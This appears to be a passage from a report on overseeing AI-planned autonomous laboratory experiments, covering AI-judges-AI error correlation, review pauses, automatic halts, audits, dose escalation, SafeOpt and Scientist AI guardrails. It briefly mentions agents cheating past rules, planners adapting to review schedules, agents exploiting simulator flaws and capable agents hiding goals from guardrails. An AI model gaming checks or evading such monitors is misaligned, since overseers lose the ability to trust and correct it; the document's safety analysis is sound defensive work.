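Human reading is slow, so many laboratories will want a second AI system to judge the results. The two systems may share errors, because they learned from much the same scientific literature and may be copies of one model. Suppose each system misses 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%. If the errors are identical, the second system will catch no false claims that the first missed.

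Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it judged, yet it approved just one cheat in 172, so a model can recognise a fault in another agent's work that it might commit itself. This offers only some reassurance, because those cheats broke an explicit rule and were visible in the code. A false belief about chemistry shared by planner and judge would break no rule, and both might accept it as obvious.

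A laboratory can estimate how much its own systems' errors overlap. It could plant 200 claims that staff know are false and count how many both systems miss. If each system misses 10% of false claims, independent systems would both miss about two of the 200, while systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about eleven. The planted claims would need to resemble the mistakes that matter, which is hard to arrange for mistakes nobody has thought of. Giving the judge different data helps more reliably than giving it a different name or a stricter prompt, because an error in reading one measurement need not recur in another.

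The usual reply to the objection is that a physical replication depends on neither system. If another laboratory follows the recipe and gets the protein, the two models' judgements don't matter. This is a strong reply for the $422 recipe. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues make the related recommendation that laboratories check high-consequence actions against independent measurements outside the agent's control.

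Replication, however, can settle a question only if the measurement is suited to it. In CAST, the drugs' effect on extra beats was so reproducible that doctors confirmed it in each patient before randomisation, but repeating that test would never have revealed the deaths. If a second laboratory had made the A-Lab's powders and run the same software on the same kind of diffraction pattern, it could have repeated the misreading. No experiment could have shown by itself that the compounds were new, because that depended on what other chemists had already made. The replicating laboratory would have to choose its own method of measurement, and somebody would have to search the literature.

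## Independent review between rounds at machine speed

Hidden assays and outside adjudicators catch a false result after the planner has produced it. A monitoring committee reviews a trial while it is still running and can recommend changing or stopping it. Committees can do this in a few meetings a year because they have months between decisions and very few options to choose from. In an AI-planned campaign, reviewers may have too little time or too much to read, and fixing one of these problems may not help with the other.

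### One committee meeting

In the blood-pressure trial, the committee's work begins when the interim analysis is due. Statisticians set a data cut, the date after which new measurements are left out of the analysis. Staff check the data for errors, and an independent group of statisticians adds the treatment labels and writes a report. Under the FDA text on E20, these independent statisticians should not sit on the committee or do other work on the trial. A charter written in advance sets out what the report contains, how often the committee meets and how it makes recommendations.

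The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends an order for committee meetings, which King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees* summarises. The committee first holds an open session with the sponsor, where they can discuss matters such as slow enrolment. The sponsor then leaves, and the committee and the independent statistician review the results for each arm in a closed session and agree on a recommendation. The committee briefly presents the recommendation in a second open session and also puts it in writing. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the committee should keep separate minutes for the open and closed sessions, and the FDA can request both after the trial.

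The sponsor normally does not see the results. But if the committee recommends stopping the whole trial, it may share the main efficacy and safety results with the sponsor, because the sponsor makes the final decision.

This procedure relies on four conditions. The committee needs time between looks to receive a proper report and discuss it. It must have few decisions to make. Its members must understand every option, which is feasible when the options are two doses and a placebo. And patients must come off the drug when the committee recommends stopping.

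The trial doesn't have to pause for this procedure. E20 notes that data can keep arriving while staff clean the interim data and the committee deliberates. If the trial then stops early for success, the sponsor should, under the draft, report the results both with and without the later data.

### Why stopping for futility is a judgement

E20 describes the decision to stop for futility as "usually not an algorithmic process". The blood-pressure trial shows why, leaving aside the choice between doses. With 200 patients per arm, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 2.8 mmHg over placebo. Halfway through, the 20 mg arm is ahead by only 0.7 mmHg. If 0.7 mmHg is the true effect, the trial has about a 4% chance of succeeding. If the true effect is 2.8 mmHg and the first half was unlucky, the chance is about 38%. A formula can produce either figure, but the committee has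 to decide which assumption is more believable and weigh any safety concerns.

Some statisticians have proposed binding futility rules, which require a trial to stop if its interim result is poor enough. These rules stop some ineffective drugs that would otherwise have passed the final test by chance, so that test can use a slightly easier threshold. But if a committee ignores the rule and continues, the risk of a false positive will be too high. The nonbinding rules that E20 prefers keep the stricter threshold, so the committee can continue without creating this problem.

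The equivalent decision in a campaign is whether to abandon a line of search, such as a particular energy source for protein synthesis. This is easier to automate because the laboratory can return to the energy source later, whereas a sponsor can't easily restart a trial after sending its patients home. A simple rule, such as dropping any ingredient that has not helped for two rounds, would do little damage when it was wrong. But a long-horizon planner may run two unrewarding rounds on purpose, so the rule would work poorly for it unless the planner can register those rounds as exploratory beforehand.

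### Three kinds of speed

"Machine speed" can mean short rounds, many rounds or large rounds. Short rounds leave no time for a meeting. With many rounds, a campaign can change direction repeatedly between meetings. Large rounds contain more candidates than the reviewers can understand.

If a committee met every 90 days, a campaign could run 108 rounds of 20 hours between meetings, or about 13,000 rounds of ten minutes. Reactions in the GPT-5 campaign took about 20 hours, but the campaign completed only six rounds in six months, so a committee could have met before every round. The difficulty would have been the number of recipes to review. At one minute per recipe, the 7,502 recipes in round 1 would take 125 hours to read, or about three working weeks, and one minute is a short time to review a recipe with more than a dozen ingredients.

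In other laboratories, each decision is quick to review, but decisions come day and night. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent connected to an instrument in Toronto that separates chemical mixtures and identifies their components. People had prepared 28 small reactions, 24 of them to test which oxidant, and how much of it, produced the most dye. The agent chose which reaction to measure next. Anyone could read the 28 options in half an hour, but during the longest period without a message from a researcher, the agent analysed a result about every 32 minutes, including overnight.

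In later simulations with the same data, Liu and colleagues assumed 15 minutes per measurement. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes in total for campaigns of 8 to 24 measurements, or between half a minute and three minutes per measurement. When an experiment is purely computational, this reasoning may take up most of the round. Even running one at a time, a researcher could repeat the 30-second experiment that John Horton and colleagues described about 259,000 times in 90 days.

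Some instruments work too fast for people to keep up within a single experiment. Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop*, give the example of LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California that collects data faster than traditional, human-directed experiments can use them. They call this a "critical timescale mismatch" and recommend more automation while people keep oversight, but they leave open what those people would oversee.

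### What staff do in autonomous laboratories

In Toronto, a researcher approved the campaign once. The approval covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples that the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's access to the instrument. After that, individual measurements didn't need separate approval. The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

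At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots also work through the night. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student receives an email and a Slack message (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The student logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. By day, people improve the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test next. Sisson puts the laboratory's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher.

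People can also work in every round without reviewing anything. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a search for aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen molecule. Between rounds, researchers tested the agents' sequences in the laboratory, ran the sequencing and returned the counts. In the later rounds, the agents analysed the counts and scored new candidates without human analysis or hypotheses to guide them. Somebody could have reviewed the next designs between rounds, but reading all 4,405 sequenced designs at a minute each would have taken 73 hours, and a reader learns much less from a DNA sequence than from a recipe.

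Ginkgo's staff had more influence on their campaign. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the company, told R&D World that people conceived the scientific direction and chose the problem after brainstorming with OpenAI. Staff could also respond to the planner's notebook between rounds. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Shetty calling the first sight of an entry written by the model "the really wild moment". A readable notebook makes review much quicker, but the planner decides what goes into it, as if a trial's sponsor wrote the monitoring committee's report.

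### How well people supervise automation

Human factors researchers have long warned that supervising a machine is difficult. Leonel da Silva and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare, serious failures, but that without the routine work they lose the skill to do so. In 2023 Mica Endsley extended the argument to AI, where more capable systems are also harder for their supervisors to understand and predict.

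People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The known flawed plates in the GPT-5 campaign were rarer still, at 0.4%. Checking an experimental plan is a different task from searching an image, so the miss rate may not carry over. Still, a reviewer who has approved 200 sound plates in a row is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first.

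There is little direct evidence from laboratories. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) review AI tools for laboratories that develop ways of making products with living cells. They write that it remains unclear how often tools that design and check protocols fail, and how much human oversight these tools need. Most such laboratories still operate at the first or second of five levels of autonomy, where people do much of the work themselves and so keep their skills. A team could measure how well its own reviewers perform by slipping a few deliberately faulty plates into each review and counting how many the reviewers catch, provided that a program blocks those plates before the robots can run them.

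### Review by batch

Reviewers could read a summary of each round instead of every recipe, just as a monitoring committee reads a report that independent statisticians prepare from patients' files. A fixed program could write the summary. It might list the highest and lowest amount of each ingredient, every ingredient that is new since the last review, the recipes closest to a limit, and the recipes least like anything already tested. For round 1 of the GPT-5 campaign, a person could read such a summary in an hour or two. Even spending ten minutes on each of the 146 plates would take about 24 hours, compared with 125 hours for the individual recipes.

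Someone other than the planner should design the report, for the same reason that E20 separates the statisticians from the sponsor. The report's categories also affect which problems a reviewer can notice. The plate that contained only glucose and ribose would have stood out in a list of unusual recipes, but probably not in a table of highest and lowest amounts, since both ingredients may have been within their limits.

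Batch review solves the problem of volume, but it doesn't help much when rounds last ten minutes, because reviewers would still receive 144 reports a day, even if each were only a page long.

### Forced pauses

When rounds are short, the team can schedule reviews by time or by number of experiments instead of after each round. This choice greatly affects how many rounds the team can complete. The table shows how many rounds fit into 90 days if each review stops the campaign for two days.

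| Length of a round | No pauses | Pause after every round | Three pauses in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 hours | 108 | 32 | 101 |
| 10 minutes | 12,960 | 45 | 12,096 |

Three pauses take up 7% of the time, however long a round is. A pause after every round would add little delay at the pace of the GPT-5 campaign, but would leave a campaign with ten-minute rounds almost no time to run. With monthly pauses, the ten-minute campaign would still run about 4,000 rounds between reviews, so reviewers would need some other protection in the meantime. One option is to pause when the campaign has changed enough, for example when a tenth of its candidates contain something reviewers have not seen.

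Pauses are probably most useful early, because an error in method recurs each time the method is used. A chemist who had read the A-Lab's first ten diffraction patterns could have questioned the software's interpretation before the lab relied on it for the other 31 claimed successes. Later pauses can be further apart if the early ones reveal no problems.

The planner may also adapt its behaviour to the review schedule. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the agent usually measured the best sample at around its seventh attempt. When it had enough injections to measure all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one on its 21st attempt. They ran that version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. If the effect is real, a planner that knows it has 500 experiments before the next review may search less selectively than one that has 50.

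### Automatic halts

A program can stop a campaign in less than a second, so automatic halts are the obvious protection between reviews. In the Toronto system, for example, the agent met 12 automatic refusals during 465 calls to its software tools. Three blocked repeated identical requests, three stopped it from submitting a sample that was already in the queue, two stopped it from setting up a campaign that already existed, and three occurred because the instrument was busy or its queue was full. The last stopped the agent from using the instrument before the researcher had switched on its access.

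These checks were useful, but most of them only controlled the flow of submissions. The agent never tried to exceed its budget or use an unapproved method, so the campaign did not test how well the system enforces those limits. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, when a researcher was active, and none came during the long unattended period. Nobody used the emergency stop. Liu and colleagues describe it as refusing further submissions, so a test should also establish what happens to measurements already waiting. The instrument's queue holds 20 measurements, which at 15 minutes each would keep the instrument busy for five hours.

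Helleckes and colleagues recommend compulsory human checkpoints whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range. This is sensible for a production process, which should give the same result every day, but the purpose of a search is to find results outside the expected range. The checkpoints would also produce many false alarms. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the limit is three standard deviations either way, chance alone would stop a campaign of 28,000 candidates about 76 times, and staff who had to respond to every stop, including at night, would soon raise the limit.

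Monitoring the controls works better. A control mixture should give the same result on every plate, so an unusual value points to a fault in the reagents or the robots rather than a discovery. With one control value on each of 480 plates, the same limit would cause one or two false halts in six months. Monitoring the controls would detect a spoiled lysate but not a badly chosen recipe. Limits for halting dangerous experiments must be based on the hazard and can't be derived from the controls.

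The A-Lab's overnight alerts have a similar gap. A jammed rack stops the robots, but nothing jams when software misreads a diffraction pattern.

### Random audits

An audit checks a random sample of the work closely, so it tends to find common faults but miss rare ones. If staff had audited 48 of the 480 plates in the GPT-5 campaign, they would have had a 19% chance of including at least one of the two flawed plates. They would have had to audit about 370 plates to raise that chance to 95%.

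Audits therefore can't replace halts where a single bad experiment can do serious harm. They are more useful for checking the other safeguards. If a thorough reading of 50 plates keeps finding problems that the batch report left out, the report needs changing. Staff should draw the sample after the planner submits its designs, so that it can't prepare the audited plates more carefully than the rest.

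### AI reviewers

Only another AI system could read 7,502 recipes with some understanding of chemistry before the next round begins. It would probably be most useful for choosing which recipes people should read. If 30 recipes were unacceptable, and an AI reviewer flagged 90% of those and 2% of the sound ones, people would have to read 176 recipes instead of 7,502. At five minutes each, that would take about two working days. They would find 27 of the 30 bad recipes, but roughly five in six of the flagged recipes would be sound, so they would have to avoid dismissing flags out of habit.

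The figures in this example are invented, and a laboratory would have to measure its own. The GPT-5 campaign is a reason to do so, because Smith and colleagues could not show that their second model's scores favoured better designs. The model might have been better at finding dangerous designs, but nobody gave it that task. Recent models are also becoming harder to monitor in general, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

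An AI reviewer can reasonably have the power to stop a round without asking anyone, because a mistaken stop usually only delays the campaign. Giving it the sole power to approve new kinds of experiment is much riskier, because a person who reads its decisions a month later may find that the campaign has run thousands of experiments because of one bad approval.

### Whether the delay is worth it

The argument against pauses is that they protect nobody. A committee interrupts a trial because patients may be taking a harmful drug, but an experiment that tests recipes in plastic wells has no patients. Pauses also delay useful results, which matters especially if the product is a medicine. OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories exist to remove it. On this view, a two-day review after each 20-hour round would lose most of the benefit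 of building the laboratory.

The opposing argument is that people can redirect a campaign only during a pause. The GPT-5 campaign gives this some support, because its largest improvement followed changes that staff made between rounds. A campaign that ran without pauses might have spent those months optimising recipes for the old lysate.

Researchers can also change a campaign outside scheduled pauses. In Toronto, about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30, without a scheduled pause. The approval system had no way to amend a running campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record and bypassed the approval step. The agent used exactly 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough. This change was harmless, but a harmful one could have bypassed approval in the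 same way.

Patients in a trial can stay in treatment while the committee reads its report, which suggests a compromise for laboratories. A laboratory making harmless protein mixtures could let the planner carry on during a review and discard the extra rounds if the reviewers object, wasting reagents at worst. During a two-day review, the planner would get two or three rounds ahead if each took 20 hours, and 288 rounds ahead if each took ten minutes. If the next experiment could hurt someone, the laboratory should hold it until the review is finished, because discarding the results would not undo the harm.

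## Limiting harm step by step when the hazards are not known in advance

Holding a dangerous experiment for review works only if somebody can tell that it is dangerous, and with a new substance often nobody can. Drug developers face this problem whenever they first give a new drug to a person, so they start at a dose that should do almost nothing and raise it in small steps. This method depends on facts about doses, most of which don't hold when searching through mixtures.

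### Raising the dose

Toxicologists usually choose the starting dose by finding the highest dose that causes no ill effects in animals, converting it to a human equivalent and dividing by at least ten. Doctors then give the drug to one or two volunteers and wait long enough for any quick reaction to appear before dosing the rest of the group.

Many cancer trials use the 3+3 rule to decide when to raise the dose. Three patients take the current dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one of the first three has such a reaction, three more patients take the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of them reacts. If two or more patients react at the same dose, escalation stops, and doctors normally treat the next lower dose as the highest tolerable one.

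Suppose a dose causes serious toxicity in 30% of patients. The chance that none of the first three patients reacts is 0.7³, or 34%. The chance that exactly one of the first three reacts and none of the next three does is 44% times 34%, or 15%. The trial therefore moves to a higher dose about 49% of the time.

| True rate of serious toxicity | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
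| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 8% |

Three patients are too few to measure a toxicity rate. If none of them reacts, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 63%. The rule is tolerable because most of the protection comes from how the procedure is designed, and little from the statistics. The steps are small, few people take each dose, and a trial that raises the dose by mistake will probably show clearer signs of toxicity at the next level.

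### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to stimulate immune cells called T cells. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes all six men had a severe immune reaction, and within a day they were critically ill with failing organs. They survived, though one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

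Both main precautions had failed. The starting dose was low compared with the monkeys' dose, but by later estimates it was enough for the antibody to occupy about 90% of its targets on human T cells. British researchers eventually found that the corresponding T cells in those monkeys lack the target, so no dose in the animals would have given a warning. Staff had also started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so they dosed the whole group in little more than an hour, about as long as the first symptoms took to appear. Waiting two hours after the first man would probably have spared the other five.

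An expert group under Gordon Duff recommended changes to both precautions later that year, and the European Medicines Agency adopted much the same approach in a 2007 guideline. For a high-risk drug, developers should now also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, and start from the lower of the two figures. They should dose the first people one at a time, observing each before dosing the next. A later Russian trial of the same antibody started at a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers had no dangerous reaction. So escalation could have limited the harm even from this drug, if it had started low enough and proceeded slowly.

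### What escalation assumes

Drug doses lie on one ordered scale, so everyone agrees which step comes next. Harm rises with the dose, so a harmless dose is good evidence that every smaller dose is harmless too. Harm appears soon enough for doctors to see it before they raise the dose again. Only the people who took the drug can be harmed, which limits how many people a bad step can hurt.

Mixtures cannot be ordered on a single scale. The earlier example of 20 reagents at five levels each allows 95 trillion recipes. If harm does rise with the amount of every reagent, a harmless test with everything at the middle level shows that every recipe in which nothing exceeds that level is also harmless. That covers 3.5 billion recipes, or one in 27,000 of the total. The test does not show whether a recipe with one reagent at the fourth level and the other 19 at the first is harmless.

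Harm often doesn't rise gradually with the amount of an ingredient. Removing some of the solvent from a reaction that gives off heat can make it more dangerous, because less liquid is left to absorb the heat. Two ingredients that are safe separately can also be harmful together. Household bleach and ammonia cleaner release a toxic gas when mixed, and testing increasing amounts of either one alone would not reveal this hazard.

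The next candidate may not resemble any earlier one. When a planner requests a new reagent, the equivalent in a clinical trial is switching to a different drug rather than raising the dose of the old one. Chemical similarity is an unreliable guide to the new reagent's hazards. Propylene glycol is a food additive, while ethylene glycol, which has one fewer carbon atom, is the poison in antifreeze.

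Whether the last two assumptions hold depends on the laboratory. A fire is obvious at once, but a technician may develop an allergy only after months of exposure. A gas leak or an escaped microbe can also reach people who had nothing to do with the experiment.

The stepwise escalation used in clinical trials does work well for the quantity of a mixture. Harm from heat, gas or poison usually grows with the amount, so a laboratory can make each new kind of mixture in a tiny volume first. The steps still have to be modest. Going from a 20-microlitre drop to a 2-millilitre tube multiplies the volume by 100 but, for the same shape, the surface by only about 22, so nearly five times as much heat has to pass through each unit of surface. A small volume also does not protect against something that can multiply, such as a virus.

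Staggering also carries over from clinical trials, if the team applies it to whatever is new. Staff learn little about the other 145 plates by running one a day early if the others contain different recipes. They learn more by running a few wells with each new reagent and waiting before running the rest, because the recipes that follow will share that reagent.

### What a clean record is worth

A record of 30,000 independent runs without an accident shows, with 95% confidence, only that a laboratory's accident rate is below about 1 in 10,000 runs. This bound comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut under which an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials has a true rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 runs without an accident would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%.

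This is weaker than it sounds even when the arithmetic applies, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean an average of three accidents in the next 30,000 runs. The larger problem is that the rule treats past and future runs as draws from the same pool. That is reasonable for a factory that repeats one process, but a planner is meant to try new kinds of experiments, so the pool changes every round.

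Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 runs used an organic solvent, and the planner now proposes using solvents in every run. Only those 30 runs are relevant, and because none had an accident, they bound the risk at about 10%. For a reagent the laboratory has never used, the record gives no bound.

Repeated runs also inflate the count. If the 30,000 runs were 7,500 recipes made four times each, and the danger lies in the recipe, there were only 7,500 trials and the bound is 1 in 2,500. If the danger lies in particular reagents and the campaign has used 40 of them without an accident, the bound on the share of dangerous reagents is only about 7%, however many runs the campaign made. A laboratory that cites its safety record should therefore state whether it is counting runs, recipes or reagents.

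### SafeOpt

Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to make "resembles earlier runs" precise. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues designed its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It is meant for searches where every test has to stay above a safety threshold, such as medical treatments that must remain comfortable. They tested it on synthetic data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended SafeOpt in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) to handle several safety measures at once, separate from the quantity being optimised, and used it to tune the controls of a small flying robot.

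The algorithm fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any setting *x* the model gives a predicted safety margin μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small near tested points and large far from them. The pessimistic estimate, or lower confidence bound, is

ℓ(*x*) = μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*),

where β sets how pessimistic to be. A margin of zero is the edge of safety. From a setting *x* that already counts as safe, the algorithm may move to a new setting *x′* only if

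ℓ(*x*) − *L* · distance(*x*, *x′*) ≥ 0,

where *L* is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. With several safety measures, *x′* has to pass for each of them.

Suppose a sealed vessel has a pressure limit and the planner chooses only the temperature. The safety margin is the gap between the limit and the peak pressure. Chemists know 40 °C is safe, and they believe the margin can't shrink by more than 0.1 bar per degree.

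| Temperature tested | Estimated gap | Lower bound | Highest temperature now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 2.2 bar | 2.0 bar | 60 °C |
| 60 °C | 1.2 bar | 1.0 bar | 70 °C |
| 70 °C | 0.6 bar | 0.4 bar | 74 °C |

The steps get shorter as the limit gets closer. This is dose escalation with a distance in place of the ordered scale, so it also works when several settings change together. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, every test in the run will be safe with whatever probability the user chooses, such as 99%. However, the search finds only the best setting it can reach through other safe settings. If the vessel were also safe at 120 °C, but not at 90 °C, SafeOpt would never reach 120 °C.

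The safety of the permitted tests depends on the smoothness assumption. If a second reaction starts at 65 °C and makes the gap to the pressure limit shrink by 0.5 bar per degree, the test permitted at 70 °C will exceed that limit by roughly 1.5 bar.

The safety proof for safe Bayesian optimization requires a particular value of β, which depends on a mathematical measure of how irregular the safety function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation had replaced this value with a convenient constant, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. Using the correct formula doesn't solve the problem, because engineers currently have no reliable way to derive the irregularity measure from what they know about a machine. In simulations, wrong values led to significant safety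 violations. The problem also matters outside control engineering. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the full study that the 2025 paper summarizes, lists automated deep brain stimulation among the algorithm's uses.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends only on *L* and a bound on the measurement noise, both of which engineers can sometimes get from physics or a good simulator. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead deliberately over-estimates the irregularity from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Any such proof needs its own assumptions, because measurements between 40 °C and 60 °C can't by themselves rule out an abrupt change at 65 °C.

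*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) gives up some safety to search more widely. It uses the upper confidence bound instead of the lower one, so it will test a setting that might be safe. This lets the search jump between separate safe regions, but it limits the total amount of violation rather than preventing it. That may be acceptable for a robot that can recover from a fall, but not for a vessel that can burst.

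In an AI-planned campaign, SafeOpt is suited to adjusting temperatures, pressures and concentrations within a fixed list of ingredients. It cannot measure how far a reagent outside that list is from the conditions already tested. It also needs a safety margin that measurably shrinks as danger approaches, and some hazards give no such warning.

### Operating limits and simulated runs

Another approach limits the laboratory instead of the search. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for self-driving laboratories, describes the laboratory's state as a long list of numbers, such as temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of material. Its operating limits are inequalities that the state must always satisfy. This extends the approved region to cover what the equipment is doing as well as the recipe.

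A filter called a control barrier function keeps the equipment inside its limits by restricting how fast it may approach them. Suppose a reactor's limit is 80 °C and the filter allows the remaining gap to close by at most a tenth per minute. The reactor may then heat by 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, but only by 0.2 °C a minute at 78 °C. At 60 °C, the filter would reduce the planner's command to heat by 5 °C a minute to 2 °C a minute, but would leave a command of 1 °C a minute unchanged.

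Before any of this, software simulates the planned operation in a model of the laboratory and releases the commands only if the whole simulated run stays within the limits. In the framework's main illustration, a planner wants to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

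*Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives no measurements from it and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence comes from other groups' systems and from benchmarks on which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmarks support having limits outside the model, but they don't show how many accidents these limits would prevent.

The simulation step has better evidence, though it comes from very safe experiments. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system in which every block of commands must pass a simulated run before the robots carry it out. In one case, an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, and the agent switched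 to seven tips.

In another case, such a check missed a pipetting problem. The agent planned a series of dilutions, each of which should have halved the concentration of a dye. When the robots ran the plan, the pipettes worked too close to the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, and carried over nearly 70% of the dye each time instead of 50%. The simulation did not catch this because it tracked volumes, which were correct. A person found the cause by watching the video.

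All of Delley and colleagues' case studies used dyes and water, so the mistake did no harm. The same kind of mistake would matter much more with a reaction whose heat nobody has measured. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that new reactions may need conservative assumptions about heat until chemists have characterised them. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) recommend using simulations as filters rather than as replacements for experiments. They add that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without achieving the real aim.

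### Scientist AI and its harm threshold

SafeOpt and *Safe-SDL* can limit a hazard only after people have named it. The most ambitious alternative is an AI system that considers many possible explanations of the data, including unwelcome ones, and estimates the danger under each. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own.

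In each research cycle, the system starts with the existing data, forms many competing theories, and gives each a probability based on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. It then looks for experiments that would reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. People run or simulate the chosen experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train two neural networks. The first learns to estimate how informative an experiment would be. To create each simulated training example, the system picks a candidate experiment, picks a theory according to its probability, and generates the result that this theory predicts. The second network learns to propose experiments, with more informative ones appearing more often, so it produces a varied set of good proposals instead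 of just one.

A guardrail then screens each proposed experiment. The same kind of system estimates the probability that the experiment would cause harm, and the guardrail rejects the experiment if the estimate is above a threshold. Because "harm" is open to interpretation, the estimate is the probability of violating at least one of several plausible readings of the safety rules.

Suppose there are three theories about what a new mixture does when heated: it turns yellow (60% probability), turns blue (39%) or explodes (1%). Heating 2 millilitres would distinguish all three and yield 1.04 bits of information on average. Warming a tiny drop would distinguish only the first theory from the other two, and yield an average of 0.97 bits. If the guardrail's threshold for the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000, it rejects the first experiment, which has a 1% chance of an explosion, and permits the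 second, so the campaign gives up only 0.07 bits. A system that kept only its most probable theory would have estimated the risk of an explosion as zero.

The threshold also has to account for the campaign's length. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000 per experiment, a campaign of 28,000 experiments, each just under that threshold, would have a 94% chance of at least one harmful event. Keeping the risk for the whole campaign to 1% would require a threshold of about 1 in 2.8 million, and it is doubtful that anyone could check whether an AI system's probabilities are accurate at that level.

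The proposal works only under demanding conditions. The true explanation, or something close to it, has to be among the theories given a reasonable probability. If no theory predicts the explosion, the estimated danger is zero and the guardrail lets the experiment proceed. The probabilities also have to be roughly right, which requires a lot of computing power, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm. The two halves of the method can also conflict, because an experiment is most informative where the theories make different predictions, and sometimes they differ on whether the experiment is dangerous.

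Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They don't expect the system to develop goals, but they call for more research on whether it could, and they warn that the risk may return if people ask it for plans of action. When it designs experiments, it might look for ways to tamper with the source of its information, so they would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider. They would start with adapted language models as guardrails, which they say are not perfectly reliable. They leave open whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against a capable agent that hides its goals.

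In an outside assessment, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven approaches to AI safety against seven ways of failing, and Scientist AI was one of the two with the fewest weaknesses. Their main objection is that such a system would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. They also think that goals might emerge anyway in a sufficiently capable system, and that a system without goals could still do harm by manipulating people or through misuse.

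The first objection is weaker in a laboratory than elsewhere, because a company could keep its strongest model as the planner and use the more cautious system only to check the experiments. The checker would still need to be good enough at chemistry to detect dangers in the proposed experiments, and detecting them gets harder as planners improve.

The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test a working system. In a related 2026 proposal that is closer to existing laboratory practice, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent AI system should screen each biological sequence an agent sends to a laboratory for synthesis. The system would predict what the product would do and halt the request for human review if the predicted danger exceeded a threshold. Because somebody could alter a dangerous sequence to evade the screening model, they recommend using several continually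 updated models. This screening does not require a general theory of the world, but it covers only the kinds of danger that the models can predict.

### When each step is safe and the sequence is not

All these methods judge one experiment or operation at a time, which can miss dangers that come from repetition. In a clinical trial in Rennes, France, for example, volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg of the drug BIA 10-2474, and daily doses of up to 20 mg, without serious harm. In January 2016 the next group began taking 50 mg a day. One man fell ill on the fifth day and later died, and four others had neurological symptoms. The danger came from repeating the dose, since earlier volunteers had tolerated larger single doses.

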